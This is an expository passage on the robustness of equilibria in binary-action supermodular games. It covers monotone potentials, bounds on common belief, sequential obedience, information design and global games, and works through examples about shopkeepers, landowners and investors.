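The numbers λᵢ allow for players who measure payoffs in different units. The inequality allows v to understate a gain, which is safe if we want to show that players take part. In the circle, we can treat a single participating neighbour as if it were always the left one, which is less helpful. With every λᵢ equal to 1, this gives a monotone potential of 0 for no participants, −1.5 for one, −2 for two and 0.5 for all three.

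### The bound

Suppose that f has a monotone potential v that is larger when everyone takes part than for any other set. Oyama and Takahashi prove that every simple event E, in every type space with a common prior, then satisfies

P(E is common f-belief) ≥ 1 − ξ(v)(1 − P(E)), where ξ(v) = 1 + M/(v(all) − v′).

Here v(all) is the value of v when everyone takes part, and v′ is its largest value for any smaller set. M is the largest fall in v when a set gains members but still leaves somebody out.

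For the shopkeepers at m = 0.4, v(all) is 0.3 and v′ is 0, the value when nobody opens. The largest fall is from 0 to −0.4, so M is 0.4. This gives ξ = 1 + 0.4/0.3 = 7/3. If the probability that all three have staff is 0.99, that event is common f-belief with probability at least 0.976, no matter what the shopkeepers know about each other.

The following table compares this guarantee with that of the original critical path theorem when P(E) is 0.99.

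| Cost m | Critical path theorem | Bound from the potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 0.3 | 0.930 | 0.985 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.976 |
| 0.45 | none | 0.960 |
| 0.49 | none | 0.826 |
| 0.5 | none | none |

The potential stops working at m = ½, because v(all) = 1½ − 3m is then 0, the same as the value when nobody opens.

If the costs differ, v(all) is 1½ minus their sum, so it is positive exactly when the average cost is below ½. Suppose the costs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The third shopkeeper opens only if they expect at least 80% of the others to, but v(all) is still 0.1. The largest fall is now 0.8, when the third shopkeeper opens alone. The constant is therefore 9, so the probability of common f-belief is at least 0.91.

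For the players in the circle, M is 2 and v(all) − v′ is 0.5, so ξ is 5.

In the four-player stag hunt, where taking part means hunting hare, the first player to join loses 1 and each later one gains 3, so the potential is 0, −1, 2, 5 and 8 for zero to four participants. M is 1 and v(all) − v′ is 3, so the constant is 4/3, but the critical path theorem gave no guarantee for this game.

### Kajii and Morris's constant

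The critical path theorem is the special case of p-belief, where player i's gain is either 1 − pᵢ or −pᵢ. These gains have a potential, v. For any set that leaves out at least one player, v is minus the sum of the members' thresholds. For the full set, v is 1 minus the sum of all the thresholds.

The empty set has the value 0 and every other incomplete set has a negative one. The potential is therefore largest at the full set exactly when the thresholds sum to less than 1, which is Kajii and Morris's condition. The largest fall is from the empty set to the set of everyone except the player with the smallest threshold. Writing Σ for the sum of the thresholds, we get

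ξ(v) = 1 + (Σ − smallest pᵢ)/(1 − Σ) = (1 − smallest pᵢ)/(1 − Σ).

This is the constant that Kajii and Morris found by linear programming.

### Why the bound holds

*Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama, 2023) gives a short proof that depends on removing types one player at a time. It starts with the types in E, removes player 1's types that don't f-believe E, then removes player 2's types that don't f-believe what is left, and continues cycling through the players in this way.

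Removing types one player at a time ends at the same event as removing all the players' types at once. The types in the largest f-evident event inside E never drop out, because they always expect no loss from taking part with each other. Whatever remains is f-evident, so it can't be larger than that event. The advantage of going one player at a time is that no two players drop out of a type profile at the same moment.

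Take a type of player i that drops out at some step. At each type profile t that includes this type, let S be the set of other players who remain just before that step. The type drops out because its expected gain is negative, so

the sum over these profiles of P(t) × fᵢ(S) is less than 0.

Suppose for now that v is an exact potential. Then fᵢ(S) is v with player i still in, minus v after player i has left. Now add up these inequalities for all the types of all the players that ever drop out, and collect the terms that belong to the same profile. If player 2 leaves a profile first, then player 3, then player 1, the terms are

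[v(1,2,3) − v(1,3)] + [v(1,3) − v(1)] + [v(1) − v(nobody)].

The values in the middle cancel, leaving v(1,2,3) − v(nobody). In every profile, this cancellation leaves v for the players whose types were in E at the start, minus v for those who remain at the end. The prior-weighted average of this difference over all profiles can't be positive.

For the shopkeepers at m = 0.4, the difference is as follows.

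| Shopkeepers with staff | Shopkeepers left at the end | Difference in v |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let x be the probability that all three have staff but at least one drops out. Each such profile contributes at least 0.3. Only profiles where somebody lacks staff can offset this, and each contributes at least −0.4. Their total probability is ε = 1 − P(E), so 0.3x − 0.4ε can't be positive, and x is at most 4ε/3. Adding the probability ε that E fails gives a total loss of at most 7ε/3.

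In general, a profile in E that loses somebody contributes at least v(all) − v′, and a profile outside E contributes at least −M. So x is at most εM/(v(all) − v′), which proves the theorem for exact potentials. For a monotone potential, we divide each type's inequality by λᵢ before adding. The change in v is at most fᵢ(S)/λᵢ, so its average is negative too, and the rest of the proof is the same.

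This argument does not depend on the number of types or on how many orders of belief it takes for them to drop out. Each profile contributes only one starting value and one final value, however many times doubt passes back and forth between the players.

The proof is similar to Kajii and Morris's, but their multipliers change from one order of belief to the next. As the number of remaining orders grows, their multiplier for player i approaches (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − Σ), which is the same as giving every player's inequality equal weight when we write the inequalities in terms of f.

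### Gains that depend on an uncertain state

Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, extend the bound to gains that depend on a state θ, such as a cost of opening that shopkeepers don't know exactly. The players may have any information about θ. Each state needs a monotone potential v(S, θ) that is largest when everyone takes part. In the constant, M becomes the largest fall in any state, and v(all) − v′ is replaced by its smallest value across states, which must be above 0.

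For example, suppose opening costs 0.3 in dry weather and 0.4 in wet weather. The largest fall (0.4) and the smallest lead (0.3) both occur in wet weather, so the constant is still 7/3. The numbers λᵢ can't vary with the state, because a type that doesn't know the state has only a single inequality to satisfy, averaged over the states it considers possible.

A cost of 0.2 in dry weather doesn't make up for a cost of 0.6 in wet weather, even if wet weather is rare. The bound has to hold for every prior, including one under which wet weather is certain.

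### Orders of leaving

To see what goes wrong without a suitable potential, suppose everyone takes part at first, and then some or all of the players leave one at a time. A player who leaves gives up the gain from taking part with those who remain. At m = 0.6, the first shopkeeper to leave gives up 0.4, the next −0.1 and the last −0.6, where a negative number means that leaving avoids a loss. The total is −0.3, so the group does better if everyone leaves.

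A monotone potential v that is largest when everyone takes part exists if and only if each player i can be given a positive weight wᵢ such that the weighted total given up is positive in every order of leaving. Given such a potential, we can take wᵢ = 1/λᵢ. The weighted amount each player gives up by leaving is then at least the resulting fall in v, so the total is at least v(all) minus v for those who remain, which is positive.

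If we have the weights instead, we can construct the potential. Set v(all) = 0, and let v(S) be minus the smallest weighted total that the players outside S can give up by leaving. One way to reach S is to reach S ∪ {i} by its cheapest order and then let player i leave. The cheapest way to reach S costs no more than this, so

−v(S) ≤ −v(S ∪ {i}) + wᵢfᵢ(S).

Rearranging gives the inequality that defines a monotone potential. Every order has a positive total, so v(S) is negative for every set S that leaves somebody out, and v is largest when everyone takes part.

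The remaining question is when such weights exist. Each order of leaving gives a list of numbers, one per player, which shows what that player gives up, or 0 if the player never leaves. If chance picks the order, each player has an average over these lists. Exactly one of the following is true:

- There are positive weights under which every order has a positive total.
- There is a random order in which no player gives up a positive amount on average.

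The two can't both be true. With such weights, any average of the lists would have a positive weighted total, which is impossible for a list with no positive numbers. If no such random order exists, the set of possible averages doesn't overlap the set of lists with no positive numbers. Both sets are convex, so a plane separates them, and its coefficients, adjusted slightly to make them all positive, give the weights. This is a form of Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The bet between players without a common prior came from the same geometry.

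So if f has no suitable potential, there is a random order of leaving in which no player expects to gain from staying. Each player assumes that those before them in the order have left and everyone else is still there. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi call this kind of condition *sequential obedience* in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*.

### Which orders do the damage?

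For three shopkeepers with equal costs, we can make all six orders equally likely. Each shopkeeper then leaves first, second or third with probability 1/3, and on average half of the others are still there. The average gain from staying is ½ − m, which isn't positive if m is ½ or more. If m is below ½, the potential exists and no random order will work.

Even if the costs differ, the shares of the others still there when each shopkeeper leaves are 1, ½ and 0 in every order, so the shopkeepers' average shares sum to 1½. When the average cost is above ½, we can choose the probabilities of the orders so that each shopkeeper's average share is below their own cost. The shopkeeper with the highest cost should tend to leave early, since even a large share isn't enough to keep them.

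It isn't always best to make the orders equally likely. Suppose that taking part in the circle costs c instead of 1.5. The first player to leave gives up 4 − c and the last gives up −c. The one in between gives up 2 − c if the right-hand neighbour is still there, but only 1 − c if the left-hand neighbour is. We can always lose the better neighbour first by having the players leave one after another to the left around the circle, starting at a random point. The average gain from staying is then

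[(4 − c) + (1 − c) − c]/3 = 5/3 − c.

If all six orders were equally likely, it would be 11/6 − c. At a cost of 1.75, players would therefore stay in that case, but leave if departures went round the circle to the left.

For p-belief, only who leaves first matters. Player i gives up 1 − pᵢ by leaving first and −pᵢ by leaving later. If everyone leaves, player i's average is therefore the probability of leaving first minus pᵢ. The probabilities of leaving first sum to 1, so we can keep each player's probability at or below pᵢ exactly when the thresholds pᵢ sum to at least 1. Kajii and Morris's type space, in which chance picks just one player at each step, was therefore enough to make common p-belief fail. It worked less well in the shopkeepers example, where it needed a cost of about 2/3, because all the players chance didn't pick would drop out together.

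### From a random order to a type space

To turn a random order into a type space, Oyama and Takahashi have to make each player unsure of their own place in the order. Chance draws k = 0, 1, 2, … with probability η(1 − η)ᵏ, where η is small, and separately draws an order of leaving. Each player in the order sees only k plus their place, so the first player sees k + 1 and the second sees k + 2. A player who isn't in the order sees ∞.

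With n players, let E be the event that everyone sees at least n. If the order always includes everyone, the lowest number is k + 1, so E occurs when k is at least n − 1. E then has probability (1 − η)ⁿ⁻¹, and we can make this as close to 1 as we like by making η small.

Suppose that, for the three shopkeepers, η is 0.005 and all orders are equally likely. Shopkeepers who see 1 or 2 have no staff, and the others have staff. The probability that all three have staff is 0.995², or just over 0.99.

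A shopkeeper who sees 3 could be anywhere in the order. Shopkeepers who see lower numbers have no staff, so the possibilities at m = 0.6 are as follows.

| Place in the order | Number k | Probability | Others with staff | Gain | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.332 | both | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| Second | 1 | 0.333 | one | −0.1 | −0.033 |
| Third | 0 | 0.335 | none | −0.6 | −0.201 |

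The expected gain is about −0.10, so this type drops out. A shopkeeper who sees 4 f-believes E, because at most one of the others lacks staff, and that happens only if this shopkeeper is third. But once everyone who sees 3 has dropped out, the shopkeeper who sees 4 is in the same position as the one who saw 3 was, and drops out at the next order of belief. The same happens at 5, 6 and every higher number.

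| Order of belief | Lowest number left | Probability that all three remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.942 |
| 100 | 103 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | 1,003 | 0.007 |

No type remains at every order, so the event that all three have staff is never common f-belief, although its prior probability is 0.99. But at m = 0.4, the shopkeeper who sees 3 would expect to gain about 0.10 and would stay, and so would everyone who sees a higher number.

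The construction works the same way for other gains. When everyone with a number below τ has dropped out, a player who sees τ believes that the players before them in the order have dropped out and the rest remain. The draw of k makes later places slightly more likely, because they correspond to smaller values of k, but this distortion disappears as η shrinks. If each player's gain from staying, averaged over the random order, is negative, then for small enough η every type with a finite number drops out. At least one player has a finite number in every profile, so common f-belief has probability 0.

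### Borderline games

The duality argument only ensures that no player's average gain from staying is positive. If it is exactly 0, the slight distortion from the draw of k might push it either way. For their published theorem, Oyama and Takahashi therefore assume a *genericity condition*, which rules out such ties. Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Supplement to "Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games"*, write it as follows: if there is no suitable potential, some random order satisfies

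the sum over S of (probability that i leaves while S remains) × fᵢ(S) < 0

for every player i who has a positive probability of leaving.

Few games fail this condition. If the averages are at most 0, any increase in the players' costs makes the averages negative. For the shopkeepers, a tie occurs only at m = ½, and even there doubt spreads, because later places in the order are slightly more likely and have fewer others remaining. With η = 0.005, each type expects a share of 0.498, slightly below ½.

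In another borderline game, neither landowner ever gains or loses anything by building a jetty. Every type with money then f-believes that both owners have money, so this event is common f-belief whenever it occurs, and a bound exists. But no monotone potential is largest when both build, because that would require at least one gain to be positive.

In the other example, owner 1 breaks even when the ferry succeeds and loses 1 on a useless jetty, while owner 2 always breaks even. Owner 1 builds only if certain that owner 2 has the money. If there is always a 1% chance that owner 2 doesn't, it is never common f-belief that both have the money, so the bound fails. The original construction doesn't show this, because no random order satisfies the strict condition. Owner 2 can't have a negative average, and owner 1 gives up exactly 0 by leaving first.

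Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited*, resolve both cases by requiring the inequality in the definition of a monotone potential only for players who could lose by taking part. The proof of the bound still works because the other players' types never drop out once they are in E. In the first example no player can lose, so any v satisfies the requirement, and we can choose one with M = 0, which gives ξ = 1.

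If even this weaker potential doesn't exist, there is a random order that involves only players who could lose, and in which no average is positive. Oyama and Takahashi then adjust the type space so that, with a small probability, one of these players is picked at random and all the others are outside E. The picked player can't tell that this has happened, and would lose by taking part alone. This extra risk makes an average of 0 negative, so doubt spreads even when there are ties. In the second example, this risk is the small chance that owner 2 lacks the money.

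### The unanimity game

Suppose that everyone in the unanimity game gains the same amount a if they all go to the first meeting place, and loses the same amount b by going there alone. The game then has an exact potential, which is b if nobody goes there, 0 if some do and a if everyone does. It is largest for the full set when a is greater than b, and the constant is then

ξ = 1 + b/(a − b) = a/(a − b).

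With payoffs of 3 and 2, the constant is 3, so an event with prior probability 0.99 is common f-belief with probability at least 0.97, whether there are two players or a hundred.

If the payoffs differ between players, Oyama shows that a monotone potential with its largest value at the full set exists exactly when

aᵢaⱼ > bᵢbⱼ for every pair of players i and j.

Only pairs matter because, in any order of leaving, at most two players give up or gain anything. The first to leave gives up aᵢ, and if everyone leaves, the last gains bⱼ. We therefore need weights for which wᵢaᵢ > wⱼbⱼ for every pair. If we choose wᵢ = 1/√(aᵢbᵢ), this becomes √(aᵢ/bᵢ) > √(bⱼ/aⱼ), which is the same as aᵢaⱼ > bᵢbⱼ.

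Now suppose that some pair has aᵢaⱼ < bᵢbⱼ. We can let player i leave first and player j last with probability q, and swap their places otherwise. Player i's average is then qaᵢ − (1 − q)bᵢ, and player j's is (1 − q)aⱼ − qbⱼ. Both are negative if q/(1 − q) lies between aⱼ/bⱼ and bᵢ/aᵢ, and such a q exists exactly when aᵢaⱼ < bᵢbⱼ.

With two players, the condition is the comparison of products that defines risk dominance. With more players, at most one can prefer the second place, because any two who did would violate the condition as a pair. For example, suppose that three friends value the first place at 3, 3 and 2, and the second place at 2, 2 and 2.5. The products are closest when the third friend is paired with either of the others, at 3 × 2 = 6 for the first place and 2 × 2.5 = 5 for the second. The bound therefore holds, even though the third friend prefers the second place.

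If the third friend values the second place at 3.5, the comparison is 6 against 7, and the bound fails. We can take q = 0.38, with friend 1 leaving first and friend 3 last. Friend 1's average gain from staying is then 0.38 × 3 − 0.62 × 2 = −0.10, and friend 3's is 0.62 × 2 − 0.38 × 3.5 = −0.09. Friend 2 always leaves in the middle and averages 0, but this average also becomes negative if we occasionally put friend 2 last. In the resulting type space, doubt spreads to all three friends, although two of them prefer the first place.

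## Exactly which equilibria are robust in two-action games?

Oyama and Takahashi proved in 2020 that, for nearly every two-action supermodular game, an action profile is robust if and only if it maximises a monotone potential. Earlier work had mostly found sufficient conditions for robustness without showing that they were necessary.

### From potentials to robustness

Takashi Ui gave the first condition after Kajii and Morris's in 2001, according to Oyama's *Robustness and Information Design* (2023). Ui considered games with an exact potential v and any number of actions. In these games, a profile a* is robust if it has a higher potential than every other profile, at least when every type with unusual payoffs is committed to a single action.

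We can prove this without using higher-order beliefs. We hold the committed types' actions fixed and choose strategies for all the other types that maximize the expected value of v. These strategies form an equilibrium, because a type that gained by switching would raise the expected value of v above this maximum.

Suppose the uncommitted types all played a* instead. The potential would be v(a*) with probability at least 1 − ε, so its expected value would fall short of v(a*) by at most εR, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest values of v. The maximising strategies give at least this expected value. Whenever players choose a profile other than a*, the potential is at least D below v(a*), where D is the gap between the highest and second-highest values of v, so under the maximising strategies they do so with probability at most εR/D.

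For the three shopkeepers with a cost of 0.4, R/D is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, the same constant as in the bound for common f-belief.

Morris and Ui extended the result to monotone potentials in 2005, provided that the game or the potential is supermodular. They also dropped the requirement that the unusual types be committed. Oyama (2015) also lists a 2009 result with Tercieux that applies the potential in several rounds.

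### Why the condition is also necessary

One direction of Oyama and Takahashi's equivalence follows from the bound on common f-belief, and the other follows from its converse. Let E be the event that all players have the payoffs of the original game. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone takes part whenever E is common f-belief. If a suitable potential exists, E is common f-belief with probability at least 1 − ξε, so the profile in which everyone takes part is robust.

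If no suitable potential exists, we can use the type space with k and a random order, and commit the types with the lowest numbers to staying out. All players then stay out in every equilibrium, however rare the committed types are, so the profile is not robust.

To test the profile in which nobody takes part, we swap the labels of the two actions. A mixed profile, in which only some players take part, needs two tests. Those who should take part must be willing to do so even if all the others stay out. Those who should stay out must be willing to do so even if everyone in the first group takes part. Each test uses a smaller game in which the other group's actions are fixed.

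For example, suppose there are four shops, and a shop's gain from opening is the share of the other three that open, minus its cost. Two shops have a cost of 0.1 and two have a cost of 0.9. There are three equilibria in which no shop randomises.

| Shops open | Potential |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The two with low costs | 0.13 |
| All four | 0 |

The potential is highest when only the low-cost shops open, so this is the robust equilibrium. All four shops would gain by opening together, but the high-cost shops would gain only 0.1 each, and either would lose 0.23 if it opened while the other stayed closed.

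Some games have no robust profile. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each can take part at a cost c. A player who takes part gains 1 if only the left-hand neighbour also does, 2 if only the right-hand neighbour does, and 4 if both do. Everyone taking part is robust if c is below 5/3. Nobody taking part is robust if c is above 2, because players who join one at a time, in the order that gives the second player a right-hand neighbour, gain (0 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2 on average before the cost. If c is between 5/3 and 2, neither of the two equilibria without randomisation is robust.

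### A robust profile that maximises no potential

Oyama and Takahashi (2024) remove the genericity condition for the two extreme profiles, in which everyone or nobody takes part. If monotone potential is defined to ignore players who could never lose by playing their part, the equivalence holds for these profiles in every two-action supermodular game. They also show that the equivalence can fail for profiles in which only some players take part when there are ties.

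In their example, player 3 always earns 0, and players 1 and 2 earn the following.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses 0 | Player 3 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0 | 2 each | 1 each |
| Both choose 1 | 0 each | 1 each |
| They differ | 0 each | 0 each |

The profile (0,0,0) maximises a monotone potential, so it is robust. The profile (0,0,1) is also robust, but it maximises no monotone potential. Suppose it did maximise one, v, with positive weights w₁ and w₂ for players 1 and 2. Both players should choose 0, so v must rise by at least the weighted gain whenever one of them switches to 1.

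Player 3 plays 1 throughout, while players 1 and 2 switch from 0 to 1. If player 1 switches first, player 1 loses 1 and player 2 then gains 1 by following, so the potential rises by at least w₂ − w₁. If player 2 switches first, it rises by at least w₁ − w₂. At least one of these bounds is nonnegative, so v(1,1,1) is at least v(0,0,1), and (0,0,1) can't be the only maximiser.

The profile is robust because player 3 is indifferent between the two actions and can randomise. If player 3 always chose 1, the others would value matching at 0 and matching at 1 equally, and a rare committed type could lead them to either one. If player 3 instead chooses 0 one time in ten, matching at 0 is worth 1.1 on average and matching at 1 is worth 0.9.

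Even if we allow for unusual types of player 3, players 1 and 2 will each choose 0 when they are at least 1/2.1 (about 48%) sure that the other does so and that player 3 has the usual payoffs. Their thresholds sum to less than 1, and player 3's threshold is 0, so the critical path theorem applies with ξ = 21. If ε is 0.001, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose (0,0,1) with probability at least 0.979 × 0.9, or 0.88. We can bring this probability as close to 1 as we like by having player 3 choose 0 less often and then making ε small enough.

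Relabelling player 3's actions would turn (0,0,1) into an extreme profile, but the game would no longer be supermodular.

### Strict and approximate robustness

Two other definitions of robustness give an exact equivalence for every profile, with or without ties. Both use the *strict* monotone potential, whose inequalities must hold for all players.

*Strict robustness* enlarges the set of nearby games by no longer requiring payoffs identical to the original ones. With probability at least 1 − ε, every player must expect payoffs within some small η of the originals. In any two-action supermodular game, a profile is strictly robust if and only if it maximises a strict monotone potential.

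Haimanko and Kajii introduced *approximate robustness*, which keeps the original set of nearby games but requires only an approximate equilibrium in them, in which no type could gain more than η by switching. A profile is approximately robust if and only if we can make it strictly robust by changing payoffs by an arbitrarily small amount.

The following examples show how the definitions differ.

| Game | Profile | Strictly robust | Robust | Approximately robust |
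|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three shopkeepers, cost 0.4 | All open | yes | yes | yes |
| Payoffs never depend on actions | Any | no | yes | yes |
| Three shopkeepers, cost 0.5 | All open | no | no | yes |
| Three shopkeepers, cost 0.6 | All open | no | no | no |

In the second game, players are always indifferent, so they are willing to play any profile. No profile is strictly robust, because a tiny change in payoffs could make all the players prefer something else. In the third game, a tiny cut in costs would make opening robust.

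The proof for approximate robustness uses the random orders of leaving. Suppose the outcome in which everyone takes part is approximately robust. Then no random order gives every player who might leave a negative average gain from staying. If one did, the numbered type space would give each type a definite reason to stay out, which would rule out approximate equilibria too. Now add a bonus of η to each player's payoff for taking part. This raises all the averages, so no order makes them all 0 or less. By duality, the game with the bonus has a strict monotone potential that is largest when everyone takes part.

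In 2007, Oury and Tercieux proposed another strict definition, which requires players to be certain that their payoffs are within η of the original ones, not just to expect a small difference. Suppose a landowner thinks there is a 1% chance that a successful ferry will earn 4 instead of 3. The expected difference is only 0.01, but the landowner can't be certain that the difference is small. In *Strict Robustness to Incomplete Information*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2025) show that the two strict definitions select the same profiles in all two-action supermodular games.

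### Does it matter what the unusual types want?

An elaboration is *canonical* if every type either has the payoffs of the original game or has a strictly dominant action. Ui's theorem covers only these elaborations. In other elaborations, an unusual type's best action may depend on what the ordinary types do.

Oyama notes that canonical elaborations are enough to test whether the extreme profiles of a supermodular game are robust. If the profile is one where everyone takes part, the worst an unusual type can do is stay out, and a committed type already does that. Canonical elaborations are also enough for mixed profiles in generic two-action supermodular games, because the type spaces used to prove necessity contain only ordinary and committed types.

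The two kinds of robustness can differ in other games, a result Morris and Ui credit to Takahashi (2020). Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and everyone earns 1 unless all three choices are the same. The common payoff is an exact potential, maximized whenever the choices are not all the same. In every canonical elaboration with small enough ε, some equilibrium almost always avoids three matching choices. But some other elaborations, with ε as small as we like, have only one equilibrium, in which every player tosses a fair coin and all three choices match a quarter of the time.

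Ui's argument fails here because unusual types may change their actions when the ordinary types do. We then need a fixed point at which the ordinary types maximise the potential and the unusual types choose best responses. The standard fixed-point theorems require the set of maximising strategies to be convex, but this set isn't. For example, the potential is maximised when two players choose heads and the third chooses tails, and also when all three switch, but not when each player independently chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

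If players can correlate their actions, we can average the two profiles themselves, and the average never produces three matching choices. According to Morris and Ui, Pram proved in 2019 that the two kinds of robustness coincide when the nearby games allow such correlation. The coin example, which concerns a set of outcomes and has many ties, doesn't show whether the two kinds of robustness can differ for a single equilibrium.

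### The designer's problem

Constructing a type space that destroys an equilibrium is an example of *information design*, the study of what someone can achieve by choosing what others learn. Suppose a town council wants the three shops to open on Sundays. Opening costs 0.6 on an ordinary Sunday. One Sunday in ten has a festival, when a shop gains 0.2 by opening even if the other two stay closed, plus the usual extra for each neighbour that opens. Only the council knows the festival dates in advance.

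If the shopkeepers settle on the equilibrium the council likes best, the council can keep quiet, and all three will open every Sunday because each expects the others to. A cautious council should instead plan for the equilibrium in which the fewest shops open.

| What the council tells the shopkeepers | Sundays on which all shops open, in the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nothing | none |
| The festival dates | 10% |
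| The best private messages | almost 80% |

Morris and colleagues show that planning for the worst equilibrium requires sequential obedience. This means that the council draws a random order of the shopkeepers, and each must be willing to open even if only those earlier in the order do. On average, half of the other shops come earlier, so a shopkeeper's average gain from opening is ½ + 0.2 = 0.7 on festival Sundays and ½ − 0.6 = −0.1 on ordinary ones. Festivals make up 10% of Sundays, so their gains can offset the losses on ordinary Sundays that make up just under 70% of all Sundays.

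To do this, the council can give out numbers as in the type space with k and the random order, and reserve the lowest numbers for festivals. Shopkeepers with those numbers know that there is a festival, so they open. Those with the next number are then confident enough to open too, and so on. This is the same kind of contagion that led shops to close in the earlier examples.

We get the same answer from the potential of all shops opening, which is 2.1 on festival Sundays and −0.3 on ordinary ones. The average stays above 0 as long as fewer than seven ordinary Sundays are included for each festival Sunday. Morris and colleagues prove more generally that, when a game has a potential and certain convexity conditions hold, a designer who wants participation should have everyone take part on the largest event where full participation maximises the average potential, and nobody otherwise. *Supplement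 to "Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games"* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) shows that, to make every equilibrium produce the planned outcome, the designer also needs the reverse condition, in which players switch from taking part to staying out.

We can think of anyone trying to upset an equilibrium as a designer who controls all the information but may change payoffs only on a rare event. In the example, the council is the designer and festivals are the rare event. At a cost of 0.6, the council can achieve almost nothing when festivals are very rare. At a cost of 0.4, the potential of all shops opening is positive even on ordinary Sundays, so the council can get them to open every Sunday, however rare festivals are. The equilibrium in which all shops stay closed is therefore not robust at that cost.

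The match is closest for strict robustness, because the council's messages leave most shopkeepers slightly unsure whether there is a festival, whereas Kajii and Morris's definition requires the ordinary types to know their own payoffs exactly.

### Information released over time

The council could secure 100% of Sundays in the best equilibrium but only 80% in the worst. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui show in *Informational Puts* (2024) that a designer can close this gap by releasing public information over time. In their model, very many players each get occasional, random chances to change their action, and everyone can see how many are taking part.

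The designer sends no signal as long as enough players take part. If participation falls too far below a target, the designer sends a signal that will probably make everyone slightly more optimistic but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. Beliefs can't rise on average, so a likely rise must come with some risk of a larger fall. If participation stays too low, the designer sends more such signals, which will probably make players optimistic enough that taking part is worthwhile even if no one else does.

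Players who expect this are confident that others will take part later, so they take part now, and the designer may never need to send a signal. The plan works unless taking part is strictly worse than staying out whatever the others do. The designer doesn't need to make a binding promise, because carrying out the plan is in the designer's interest if participation does fall.

The shopkeepers' private numbers worked by making each shopkeeper unsure what the others believed. Here everyone has the same information, and confidence spreads from later decisions to earlier ones.

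### Payoffs observed with a little noise

In a *global game*, payoffs depend on a state such as the strength of trade, and each player sees the state with a small error. Whatever the others do, taking part is best if the state is high enough, and staying out is best if it is low enough. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* shows that as the errors shrink, only one strategy profile survives repeated elimination of dominated strategies, for any number of players and actions. But this profile may depend on how the errors are distributed.

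Sequential obedience explains the dependence. Suppose all players use the same cutoff and take part when their signal is above it. A player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff expects only those with higher signals to take part. Ranking the players from highest signal to lowest gives a random order in which each player counts only on those who come earlier. Different errors produce different random orders, and if errors can be correlated between players, they can produce any random order.

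Morris and colleagues use this to show that some distribution of errors selects a profile exactly when the profile satisfies the strict versions of sequential obedience and its reverse. Every distribution selects the same profile exactly when that profile maximises a strict monotone potential. The results for the players in the circle are as follows.

| Cost of taking part | Selected profile |
|---|---|
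| Below 5/3 | Everyone takes part, whatever the errors |
| Between 5/3 and 2 | Depends on the errors |
| Above 2 | Nobody takes part, whatever the errors |

If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, all six rankings are equally likely, and everyone takes part when the cost is below 11/6. At a cost of 1.9, everyone stays out with such errors, but everyone takes part if the errors are correlated so that the player with the middle signal always has a right-hand neighbour whose signal is higher.

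In two-action supermodular games, the profiles that don't depend on the errors are therefore exactly the strictly robust ones, even though strict robustness allows far more type spaces than those with small errors. Simple errors can also be enough for a designer who judges information by the outcome in its worst equilibrium. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) find that with a continuum of identical players, the kind of information found in global games gives this designer the best outcome possible.

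### When the original game has incomplete information

So far, the original game has had complete information. Morris and Ui ask what an economist can predict if the model already includes uncertainty and is only approximately right about players' beliefs.

They start with two players who have no information about which of two equally likely states has occurred. In the first state, each player earns 1 if they choose the same action. In the second, each earns 1 if they choose different actions. Otherwise, they earn nothing. Each player therefore earns ½ on average, whatever the two choose.

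Now suppose that each player can narrow a number n down to two neighbouring values, as in the email game. The first state occurs when n is odd, and the second when n is even and positive, so each player still considers the two states almost equally likely. At n = 0, player 1 has a dominant action. This determines player 2's best response at the next number, which determines player 1's at the one after that, and so on. In the only equilibrium, the players match in the first state and differ in the second, so they almost always earn 1.

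No ordinary equilibrium of the original model gives this result. It would require a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player. Neither player learns anything about the state from their own recommendation, but the two recommendations together reveal it. Morris and Ui therefore allow such recommendations in both the original model and the nearby games, and call the resulting equilibria *belief-invariant*. They prove that if a game has a potential, the outcomes that maximise the potential's expected value form a robust set.

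In a supermodular game with a potential, if only one ordinary equilibrium maximises the expected potential, that equilibrium is robust and no mediator is needed. For example, suppose state n = 0, 1, 2, … has probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. In state n, two investors each earn 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ if both invest, and a lone investor loses 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. The investors' information is again like that in the email game. This game has three equilibria without randomisation.

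| Equilibrium | Expected potential |
|---|---|
| Never invest | 0.53 |
| Always invest | 0.47 |
| Both invest in states 0 to 5, neither from state 7 | 0.71 |

Only the third equilibrium is robust. In it, the investors choose the risk-dominant actions in every state except 6, where one invests and the other doesn't. A global game would give a similar result, but it would need states in which investing or not investing is dominant, and this game has none.

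Morris and Ui also extend the equivalence for two-action supermodular games. Except when there are ties, the profile in which everyone always takes part is robust whatever the prior if and only if there is a monotone potential that is largest at that profile in every state.

### More than two actions

Maximising a monotone potential is still enough for robustness when players have more than two actions, as long as the game or the potential is supermodular. Nobody has shown whether it is also necessary in supermodular games. Sequential obedience doesn't help directly, because its definition assumes that each player switches only once, from one action to the other.

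Morris and colleagues report that any supermodular game has at most one strictly robust outcome. That outcome must be a profile in which no player randomises, and global games must select it for every distribution of errors. The converse fails in some symmetric games with two players and three actions each. In these games, global games select the same profile for every distribution of errors, but other small changes in information and payoffs can prevent players from choosing it.

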